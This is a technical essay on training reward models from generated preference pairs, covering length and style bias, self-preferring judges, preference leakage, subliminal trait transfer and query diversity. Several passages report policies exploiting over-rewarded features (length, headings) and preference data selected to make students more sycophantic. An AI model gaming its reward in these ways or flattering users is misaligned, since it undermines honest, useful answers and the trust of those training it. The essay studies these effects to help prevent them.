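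The same arithmetic gives no weight to a quality that both sources have equally. Yang and colleagues replaced their harmlessness prompts with four pairs of phrases about harm alone, such as "harmless response" and "harmful response", and the policy then often gave replies unrelated to the conversation. None of the phrases mentioned relevance, so the two sources probably strayed from the topic about equally often, and a safe reply lost no reward for being irrelevant. When GPT-4 compared only harmlessness, it still preferred this policy to the one trained on the judge's labels in 80% of cases, so a developer who checked only that quality would have missed the problem.

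### How "Thank you" spreads

Yang and colleagues cut politeness from their prompts because of replies that opened with "Thank you" or "Sorry". These openings had the opposite cause, a feature with too much weight. They wanted replies that were also relevant and helpful, not generic pleasantries.

Such an opening can spread even when it is uncommon in the training pairs, because the policy amplifies differences between the sources. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy under the standard objective is

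$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{P_+(y \mid x)}{P_-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio between the sources is raised to the tenth power. Suppose "Thank you" opens 10% of the responses from a polite prompt, 5% of those from a rude prompt, and 2% of the starting model's replies. If the opening is independent of the rest of the reply, the best policy opens with "Thank you" 97% of the time. Training normally stops well short of this optimum but moves toward it.

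It is hard to know when to stop training without an outside measure of quality. Yang and colleagues chose the number of training steps and the penalty by comparing average rewards from RLCD's own reward model. That is a natural choice at a cold start, but it can't detect a policy that has improved only on what the reward model over-rewards.

### Length in RLCD's pairs

A feature like length can keep adding to the score without limit. If response lengths in both sources follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $s$ and means $m_+$ and $m_-$, the log ratio for length is linear, with slope $(m_+ - m_-)/s^2$. With means of 60 and 40 tokens and a standard deviation of 30, every extra 100 tokens adds 2.2 points, enough for a 90% predicted preference for the longer response if the two are otherwise equal. Real lengths aren't normally distributed, but the example shows how a modest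 difference between sources can lead the model to keep rewarding extra length.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much length matters to reward models based on LLaMA-7B. They trained the models on three datasets: about 20,000 human comparisons of answers from WebGPT, a question-answering system; 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers ranked by votes; and RLCD's 40,000 helpfulness pairs. They sampled eight responses to each query, calculated the correlation between score and length, and averaged the correlations over queries. They then retrained the models on balanced data, discarding pairs until the preferred response was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount.

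| Measure | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length baseline | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The WebGPT column shows that human-labeled pairs can have this problem too. People chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model trained on their choices had the strongest correlation with length. Balancing barely helped with RLCD, unlike with the other datasets.

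Singhal and colleagues suspect that a few easy examples dominate training. They tracked the score difference for each training pair over several epochs and found that most differences stayed near zero. When the reward model was confident, it usually scored the longer response higher, both when this matched the label and when it didn't.

The log ratio suggests two further reasons why scores still correlated with length after balancing. Length can be balanced across the whole dataset and still predict the preferred response for particular kinds of query, as in the headings example. Prompting for a helpful answer also produces more facts and explanation, and a reward model that scored only those would still score longer responses higher. The 0.62 correlation therefore doesn't prove that the model trained on balanced data was measuring length itself.

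A reward model can beat the length baseline by 17 points and still give scores that closely follow length. The accuracy comes from pairs in which one response was meant to be helpful and the other unhelpful, so the model can also use tone and effort to tell them apart. The eight sampled responses all come from one ordinary prompt, so they probably differ much less in effort, which leaves length as one of the main things that still varies.

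Reinforcement learning on RLCD's scores raised the average response length from 59 to 94 tokens. Singhal and colleagues grouped responses by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Gains within the groups accounted for only 27% of the total gain in reward, and the other 73% came from moving to longer responses.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length, $1 - \lvert \text{length}/120 - 1 \rvert$, which is highest at 120 tokens. Simulated annotators (language models prompted to imitate human raters) preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 64% of the time, compared with 63% for the policy trained on the learned reward. With 500 test queries, a one-point difference is within sampling noise. On this test, training a reward model on 40,000 preference pairs gave no detectable advantage over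 using a hand-picked target length.

These were small models, and Singhal and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, but length bias persists in newer models. *Olmo 3* reports that when pairs come from a larger and a smaller model, the preferred responses are longer. According to the paper, models often learn this bias along with the useful signal, and their own responses then become significantly longer. For its chat data, the Olmo team kept only pairs in which the two responses differed in length by no more than 100 tokens.

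### Three headings become eighty-one

The log ratio fixes scores only for responses that at least one source might write. Both probabilities are zero for any other response, so its score depends on how the model generalises. Geng and colleagues showed how far a model can generalise. They collected responses with known numbers of bold section headings, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on them with DPO, and counted the headings in its answers to new queries.

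| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with three headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings to three | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with three headings to another with three | 6.1 |

Heading use changed in the direction the formula predicts. Headings became more common when the preferred source used more of them, rarer when it used fewer, and stayed about as common when the sources didn't differ. No response in the three-over-two data had more than three headings, but the policy learned to turn almost every word into a heading. Preference training taught it only that more headings were better, whereas imitation pulled it towards the number in its training data.

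Someone checking generated data by eye can easily miss this problem, because each response looks ordinary and a difference of one heading looks harmless. The problem appears only after a policy has trained on the pairs. A separate reward model might level off sooner than DPO did here, but it would not learn that eighty headings is too many from pairs that compare two headings with three.

### A hint changes the style most

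Recent work on reasoning models has measured which tokens a log ratio weights most heavily. In on-policy self-distillation, a language model writes a solution and then computes the probability of each token twice, once with only the problem in its prompt and once with a correct solution added as a hint. The difference between the two log probabilities is the training signal for each token. This is again $\log P_+ - \log P_-$, where $P_+$ is the model with the hint and $P_-$ is the same model without it.

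Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RLCSD*, sorted the tokens of maths solutions into task tokens (numbers, operators and mathematical symbols) and style tokens (words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", and line breaks). The average size of the signal was 0.263 on style tokens and 0.083 on task tokens. A model that has seen the solution writes more briefly and assertively, and training on the signal passes on that style. In their experiments, responses became shorter and training sometimes became unstable. Part of the threefold difference may arise because the next digit in a calculation is often nearly certain with or without a hint, but this doesn't explain the shorter responses as well.

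Their remedy resembles the matching rule for contrasting prompts. They computed the signal a second time with a wrong solution as the hint, using the same template, so the wrong answer was also presented as correct. Subtracting one signal from the other cancels much of the style that any hint produces. Training with the correct hint alone lowered Qwen3-4B's average on three maths competitions from 75.5% to 74.8%, while training with the difference between the two signals raised it to 78.4%. On logic puzzles, the correct hint alone raised accuracy from 60.1% to 61.5%, and the difference raised it to 68.2%. The method trains a policy and needs problems with checkable answers, so it doesn't directly apply to training a first reward model. But it shows that matching the two sources more closely can improve results as well as reduce the effects of style.

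### Implicit and explicit reward models

DPO's log ratio $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ can serve as a score, so every policy trained with DPO is an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model is the usual kind, with a linear output layer. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, so the best score is the same log ratio for both. However, they generalise differently from a limited number of pairs.

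Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training step on a pair changes the score of some new response $\bar y$ to a query $\bar x$. Let $h(x,y)$ be the hidden representation, the vector that the language model computes from the query and response. If training leaves these representations fixed, an explicit reward model's score for the new response changes in proportion to

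$$h(\bar x, \bar y) \cdot \big(h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l)\big).$$

The new response's score rises if its representation is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the dispreferred one. Representations capture much of a text's meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response should also score higher. For an implicit reward model, the change also depends on which exact tokens the responses share, so a paraphrase that shares few tokens with the preferred response can drop in score even when the preferred response's score rises.

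To test this, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right 100% of the time and the implicit ones about 2%, so the implicit models almost always ranked disagreement above agreement.

The difference was smaller on realistic data. This table shows average accuracy for six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback.

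| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row goes against the general pattern, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why. They do rule out one popular explanation for the weakness of implicit models, which is that these models have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. In a puzzle that involved finding a closed route through every point of a network, an implicit model recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but could not write any.

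These results suggest that policies trained with DPO pick up a generator's exact wording, such as a fixed "Thank you" opening, more readily than a separate reward model would. But an explicit reward model gives no obvious protection against cues like length and general tone, because they survive paraphrase and a hidden representation can encode them.

### When length and politeness are quality

A longer or politer reply is sometimes better. Yang and colleagues concede that opening with "Thank you" or "Sorry" makes replies more harmless, and say they removed these openings for a fairer comparison with the judge's labels. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate goal, since longer answers can be more informative. When a user asked what Thomas Edison invented, the policy trained on the judge's labels replied only that he was an American inventor and businessman. RLCD's policy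 wrote a much better answer of about 130 words, which included the phonograph and the motion picture camera, although it was repetitive and mentioned electric light in all five sentences.

The length experiments partly support this view. A policy trained only to reach a target length beat its starting model. But when Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest, it won only 52% of comparisons, although these responses averaged 117 tokens and the trained policy's averaged 98. Training for length without the penalty for drifting from the starting model gave an average of 163 tokens and a win rate of 51%. So the simulated annotators weren't just rewarding length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the policy reaches the target length by writing more descriptively.

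The results of balancing the data support a similar conclusion. Balancing RLCD's pairs shortened the policy's responses from 94 to 82 tokens, and the annotators preferred them to the ordinary policy's responses only 44% of the time. Length was evidently correlated with something useful in these pairs, and balancing removed some of it, though discarding pairs also left less data. On Stack Exchange, balancing cut responses from 257 to 148 tokens and the shorter ones won 57% of the time, so the reward model's preference for length had apparently been making responses worse.

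Even where longer answers are better on average, the log ratio can give length the wrong weight, because it weights a feature by how well it separates the sources, not by how much it improves a response. In the wine stain example, adding a warning about the dryer makes the answer longer and better. Adding "Thank you for your question, and I'm sorry to hear about your shirt" makes it longer and politer but doesn't help remove the stain. If the preferred source tends to include both sentences, the reward model can learn to reward both.

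Using more generators doesn't fully solve this. Curci and colleagues note that if stronger models do write longer answers, length will stay linked to the label however many models a developer adds, because the link comes from the models rather than from how the developer paired them. To learn how much length itself matters, a reward model needs pairs in which the longer response isn't the better one. Politeness poses the same problem, so some developers ask for good and bad responses in the same range of tones.

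## Does the reward model inherit its generator's tastes and errors?

The reward model learns the generator's standard for a good answer, including its errors, even when the developer has matched the two responses in every pair for length, tone and format. The responses then differ only in the way the developer asked for, but the generator determines what that difference consists of.

### A false belief in the preferred responses

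Take a generator that wrongly treats a hot dryer as the best way to finish off a wine stain. One prompt asks for correct advice, and another asks for advice in the same style with a mistake in it. When asked for correct advice, the generator recommends the dryer in 90% of its responses and warns against it in 10%. When asked for a mistake, it often writes the opposite of what it treats as true, so it warns against the dryer in 60% and recommends it in 40%. Among pairs that disagree about the dryer, the odds that the label favours it are

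$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.4} = 13.5,$$

so a well-trained reward model predicts that people will prefer the harmful advice 93% of the time. Generating more pairs would only make it more certain. The same generator, if asked to check the labels, would probably approve them.

Like any other feature, an error affects the scores only if it is more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, or the reverse. When the chosen responses come from a stronger model and the rejected ones from a weaker model, the reward model learns to reward only the errors that the stronger model makes more often. Tastes affect the scores in the same way but are harder to catch because there is no fact to check them against.

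The evidence on how often this happens is indirect. Most of it comes from using language models as judges, which shows whether related models judge by the same standard.

### Do judges favour text like their own?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then choose between their own summary and one by another model or a person. If two judges applied the same standard, their preferences for their own summaries would add up to 100%. For example, if GPT-4 gave its own summary 60% against GPT-3.5's, GPT-3.5 would give its own 40%. The actual sums were above 100%, so at least one judge in each pair favoured itself.

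GPT-4 also picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples raised their accuracy at this above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose with it. Panickssery and colleagues took this as initial evidence that recognition causes the preference, and warned that a reward model might favour models similar to itself. But they didn't control for the quality of the summaries, so the models may have preferred their own summaries because they were better.

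*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a maths problem that only one of two models had solved, it was right about 97% of the time. That figure is high because its own solution was seldom the wrong one. When its solution was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Judges were less likely to favour their own wrong answers when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

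A judge that can't solve a problem might choose any wrong answer, whoever wrote it. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. Part of this drop comes from the measure itself, because a judge that guesses at random votes for its own wrong answers 50% of the time. But some self-preference was real. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers 23 points more support than other models' wrong answers.

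This correction matters less for training data than for whether judges favour answers because they wrote them. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only replacements that contained the same mistake as the judge's answer. So a judge will often accept its own mistake in an answer it didn't write, and the label is just as wrong as if the judge had favoured its own answer.

Judges may also favour responses from models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of open models, with no judge seeing its own text. They compared how often each family's responses were supported by the judge from that family and by the other three judges. The same-family judge gave more support in every case, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama and by as much as 8.4 for Gemma. Controlling for quality with human verdicts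 didn't shrink the effect, although the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

One likely reason is familiarity, since the judges gave each token about twice the probability, on average, in text from their own family. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. A reward model built on a language model could pick up the same bias because it starts from the same representations of text.

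The effect varies between model families. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in Claude and GPT judges but none in Llama or Mistral judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested newer models as judges of medical answers and found self-preference in all of them. It was largest in two GPT judges whose own answers ranked only second and fourth overall.

### Preference leakage

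*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge also favours other models trained on its text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered 30,000 queries. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the three generators judge the fine-tuned copies against each other.

The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score for a pair of teachers averages this excess across both teachers, each judging its own student. It was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage is common but doesn't occur with every pair.

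For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the generator:

| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The judges recognised their students' text little better than chance, but a small classifier trained to do so identified the right student 82% of the time. Style explained part of the leakage. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, having another model rewrite the responses to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. About half the leakage remained, which suggests that matching style isn't enough to remove it, though the rewriting may also have missed some of the style.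 Leakage was weakest on maths and stronger on subjective tasks such as writing, where developers most need a reward model.

When the generators only labelled pairs for DPO and didn't write the answers, the score fell to 5.2%, so labels alone seem to pass on less of a model's taste than its text does. Pairs labelled by construction contain both, but Li and colleagues didn't test such pairs, and their judges were prompted language models rather than trained reward models. Nobody has measured how much a reward model trained on one generator's pairs would favour that generator's students.

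### Can a trait pass through unrelated data?

A generator's tastes and errors appear in its text, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that traits can also pass through data that seem unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers filter out everything except numbers and fine-tune a student model on the lists. The student then says "cat" more often when asked for its favourite animal. The effect is most reliable when teacher and student share a base model.

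Nief and colleagues argue that this transfer is a fragile side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Transfer rose and then fell as they made the matrices larger, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with an empty system prompt, close to the 9% baseline.

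This is only slightly reassuring, since developers often train reward models with LoRA too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which also used LoRA, found transfer in all eight new tasks it tried. Transfer can also occur when the data is text rather than numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model that preferred a particular animal paraphrased ordinary text. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and transfer occurred even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

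Several experiments have used preference data. For *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral Qwen model wrote five number lists per prompt. A second copy of Qwen acted as the judge and scored each list $c$ by

$$\Delta s = \log P(c \mid \text{cat-loving prompt}) - \log P(c \mid \text{neutral prompt}).$$

The highest-scoring list became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring list the dispreferred one. DPO on these pairs raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points over a control, and reversing the labels lowered it by 7.9 points. The effect was weaker for pandas. A judge labeled these pairs, but the score is the same kind of log ratio that contrasting prompts produce.

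Selecting pairs can have a similar effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes using a small OLMo model to pick 25,000 of 740,000 existing preference pairs that looked unrelated to sycophancy but slightly favoured it. Students trained on these pairs with DPO became more sycophantic than students trained on a random subset. Unlike the original effect, this kind of transfer also occurs when the student has a different base model. But it required deliberately selecting about 3% of the data, and ordinary generation is unlikely to reproduce such a selection by accident.

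*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports the experiment closest to training against a reward model. A student model wrote invented syllables or numbers, and its only feedback was a score from a judge that preferred one animal. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference moved towards that animal. The effects were small, roughly a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animals' names. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

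All of these experiments trained a policy. Subliminal transfer from generated pairs to a separate reward model appears to be untested in published work. A simple test would be to train a reward model on a cat-loving generator's number pairs, then check whether it scores "cat" above "dog" as an answer to a question about favourite animals.

### What the base model contributes

A reward model can also inherit tastes from the pretrained model it is built on, rather than from the pairs or their generator. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave higher ranks than Gemma-based models to words about individual achievement, such as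 "success", and lower ranks to words about relationships, such as "love".

Those ten models had different training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own pairs of reward models, one on Llama 3.2 3B and one on Gemma 2 2B. Each pair used identical data and settings, so any systematic difference had to come from the base model. The gap was widest at the start of training and narrowed over time, but with 77,000 preference pairs it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even that many didn't close the gap between Qwen and the other two. The same difference was already present in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models.

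A first reward model usually has less data than that. Kim, Bae and colleagues trained ALMoST's reward model on 13,687 pairs, and RLCD used about 40,000 per task. With that little data, the reward model probably keeps some of the base model's values, especially on subjects the pairs don't cover. Generated pairs may also correct those values less than the same number of varied human judgements would, although the experiment didn't test this.

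A developer can measure the base model's influence by training different base models on the same pairs, and the data's influence by training one base model on pairs from different generators. Christian and colleagues made the first comparison. They also compared two preference datasets and found that the choice made little difference to the gap between reward models built on different bases, but neither dataset consisted of pairs from a single generator.

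### When one family fills every role

A developer might use one model family for the generator, the reward model's base, the policy and the final evaluator. In the dryer example, the generator would write the bad advice into the preferred responses, and the reward model's base might already favour it. The policy would probably give that advice even before training, and the evaluator would rate it highly. Every score the developer sees could improve while the advice damages more shirts. Researchers have mostly tested these effects separately, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

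Replacing the evaluator is the easiest change because it requires no new training data. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) gives some evidence that it helps. Qwen2.5-72B answered 66.5% of factual questions correctly when they were accompanied by a misleading appeal to authority. Having models from its own family check its answers raised this to 74.0%, but a chain of models from different families did better on three of the four biases tested.

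Using several generators to write the training pairs can reduce inherited errors. Suppose the generator that is wrong about dryers is joined by two with the opposite tendency, which recommend the dryer in 10% of their correct answers and 60% of their deliberately flawed ones. If each of the three writes a third of the pairs, the answer recommending the dryer is labelled as better in 36% of the pairs where only one answer recommends it, down from 93%. If two of the three generators share the error, the figure is 64%. Mixing generators therefore helps only if most of them are right.

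Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that a label is right when the models tend to make the same mistakes. If each model is wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, even after allowing for accuracy.

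Whether mixing sources of preference data helps depends on the goal. Wang and colleagues found that pooling responses from several models improved results on general benchmarks but made policies less safe, as their GPT-4o pairs also did. Li and colleagues found that replacing part of one generator's text with human writing or other models' text reduced leakage roughly in proportion to the amount replaced, with no safe threshold.

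The developer can have each model family write both answers in its own pairs, which avoids the shortcuts that a fixed pair of generators creates, and then compare the labels across families. Where the labels conflict over what counts as a good answer, a few human judgements are more useful than many more generated pairs.

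## How are queries, wording and tone varied?

A developer can vary the data a good deal by changing a single generator's prompt, without adding another model family. The queries determine the range of situations in which the reward model learns to score. Both responses in a pair answer the same query, so the query alone can't predict which one is labelled as preferred. Wording and tone can, because they may differ between the two responses.

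*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of training data that covered too narrow a range. Anthropic's data on good behaviour for training Claude 4 came mostly from ordinary chat. Kutasov and colleagues later generated scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by unethical means, and looked for good transcripts to fine-tune on. Anthropic's preference model worked worse for selecting them than a prompted judge. The researchers suspect the preference model was a poor guide to good behaviour in such scenarios.

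### Growing a set of queries from ten examples

ALMoST's 10,000 queries grew from ten that Kim and colleagues wrote by hand. They followed Self-Instruct, a 2022 method that started from 175 hand-written tasks. Each prompt showed LLaMA-30B ten example queries and had it write another. Seven examples stayed the same and three came from the queries generated so far, so the prompt kept changing. Kim and colleagues also sampled queries at a temperature of 1.2, compared with 1.0 for responses. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more common.

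They then dropped queries with words such as "image" or "video", presumably because a text model can't handle those media, and queries that overlapped too much with an earlier one. They measured overlap with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$, the usual score is $2L/(m+n)$. They kept a new query only if it scored 0.5 or less against every earlier one. Suppose the set already contains "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?"

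| New query | Shared words | ROUGE-L | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I get coffee out of a cotton shirt? | 9 | 0.86 | No |
| How do I get a refund for a cotton shirt? | 7 | 0.67 | No |
| What removes a Merlot stain from fabric? | 1 | 0.11 | Yes |

The filter discards the refund question, even though it is about something new, and keeps a rewording of the original, so it guarantees varied phrasing but not varied subjects. To see what the queries were about, Kim and colleagues charted the 20 most common main verbs and the nouns that went with them.

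Yang and colleagues took RLCD's queries from existing datasets. They thought they could probably have generated these queries from a much smaller seed set, but didn't try it.

### Topic, difficulty, persona and mood

A developer can also specify the variety in advance. Combining 50 topics, 3 levels of difficulty, 20 personas (short descriptions of the person asking) and 4 moods gives 12,000 combinations, and each can go into a prompt for a new query. One query might come from a hotel laundry manager calmly asking which enzyme breaks down wine pigment, and another from a student who has spilled wine on his only good shirt an hour before an interview. Drawing the attributes independently is best, because if angry users only ask about billing, the reward model gets no examples of how to answer an angry user with a stained shirt.

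Mood should be a separate item in the list because the right tone for a reply depends on it. A joke may suit the laundry manager but annoy the student. A reward model can learn this only from pairs where the mood varies and the label accounts for it.

Projects that train a model on a written list of values usually generate queries from that list. For *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues divided Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, into sections. They generated scenarios in which a user needs advice on a hard problem, then had Claude draft and revise both the user's message and the response. The model fine-tuned on the result misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios. The rate was 2% when the queries weren't revised, a difference within the margin of error, and 19% when the responses weren't revised. Revising the queries evidently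 mattered much less than revising the responses, at least for fine-tuning.

Personas don't guarantee realistic variety. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play people being asked by a persuader to donate to a children's charity, giving each the persona of a real participant in an earlier study. With ordinary prompts, their donations still matched the real distribution less closely than with the method described below. With both kinds of prompt, the simulated people wrote at a higher reading level than the real ones. Generated queries may have the same fault, which would leave the reward model's training data with few of the short, careless messages that people type.

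### Why repeated requests give similar results

When a developer repeatedly asks a language model for a US state, it keeps answering California or Texas, a tendency researchers call mode collapse. Similarly, if the developer asks for a laundry question a thousand times, a large share of the questions will probably be about the same few stains.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of it to the human preferences on which most chat models were trained. People like familiar text, so they tend to choose the more typical of two equally good responses. Zhang and colleagues write the reward learned from such choices as

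$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $u(x,y)$ is how good the response really is and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, whose probabilities stand in for typicality. (They also include a noise term.) To test this, they took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a public set of rated responses, in which both responses had the same rating for correctness. The more probable response tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model.

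With this reward, the best policy under the standard objective is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{u(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the base model writes four equally good queries with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. With $\gamma = 3$, the trained model writes them with probabilities of 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. The rarest now turns up once in a hundred samples instead of once in ten. (The fitted values of $\alpha$ can't go straight into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the log probability per token, and the formula uses that of the whole response.)

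A preference for typical text can't be the whole cause of the lost diversity. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at each stage in the training of Tülu 3 70B and found 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after fine-tuning on example responses and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss came before any training on preferences. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, reports that the markers separating the user's turn from the model's also narrowed the output, even on their own, and that a high sampling temperature didn't restore the diversity.

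*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can also be more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety. For queries, the natural target is what real users ask, but a developer training a first reward model may have no sample of real queries. A set that scores higher on diversity could just contain more questions that nobody would ask.

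### Asking for several at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no training. They prompt the model for several responses, usually five, and the probability of each. They reason that the most typical answer to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, but the most typical answer to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set. The prompt can also limit responses to those with a probability below a threshold, such as 0.10, and lower thresholds gave more variety.

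They and others use several measures of diversity:

| Measure | Calculation | More diverse if |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | 1 minus the average cosine similarity between vectors that represent the texts' meaning | Higher |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared word sequence, relative to length | Lower |
| Distinct-N | Share of N-word sequences that are unique | Higher |
| Coverage | Share of the known correct answers that appear at least once | Higher |

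In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of ordinary prompts, with larger gains for stronger models. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For jokes, the average rose from 1.83 with single requests to 2.93 when the prompt asked for a list of five, and to 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. For poems, the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. Asking for a list accounted for nearly all of the improvement in jokes but about a third of it in poems.

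*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts doubt on the value of the probabilities. On simple questions with many correct answers, it compared verbalized sampling with a simple prompt that asks for all the answers at once. Within the first 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the correct ones with the simple prompt and 87.2% with a version that asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. A developer can probably get much of the benefit by asking for a list without probabilities.

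In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition maths questions under several kinds of prompt. They then had Qwen3-32B solve the questions and fine-tuned three small Qwen models on the solutions. This table shows average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

| How the questions were requested | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.8% |
| One at a time | 30.6% |
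| Five in a list | 34.3% |
| Five with probabilities | 36.1% |
| Five with probabilities, over several turns | 37.5% |

Training on questions requested one at a time was worse than no training. The different prompts may also have changed how hard or how well posed the questions were, so diversity may not explain all of the differences. The small models learned to solve problems rather than score solutions, but a reward model would learn just as little from a thousand near-copies of one question.

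Other remedies change how responses are selected. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, mentions DivPO, which favours responses that are both good and rare. This makes sense for training a policy to be more varied. But in data for a reward model, rare responses should be as common among the dispreferred responses as among the preferred ones, or the model will learn to reward rarity.

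### Varying the instructions

The prompts that produce the two responses can also vary. For harmlessness, RLCD chooses at random among 16 pairs of phrases, which Yang and colleagues modelled on the principles in *Constitutional AI*. This random choice weakens any trace that a particular phrase leaves in the text.

Suppose a third of the responses prompted with the phrase "simulating a wise, ethical person" contain a proverb, compared with 1% of the responses from every other prompt, positive or negative. If the developer used only this phrase and its opposite, a proverb would add $\log(33/1) \approx 3.5$ points to a response's score. If the developer used all 16 pairs equally, proverbs would appear in 3% of preferred responses, and the bonus would fall to $\log 3 \approx 1.1$.

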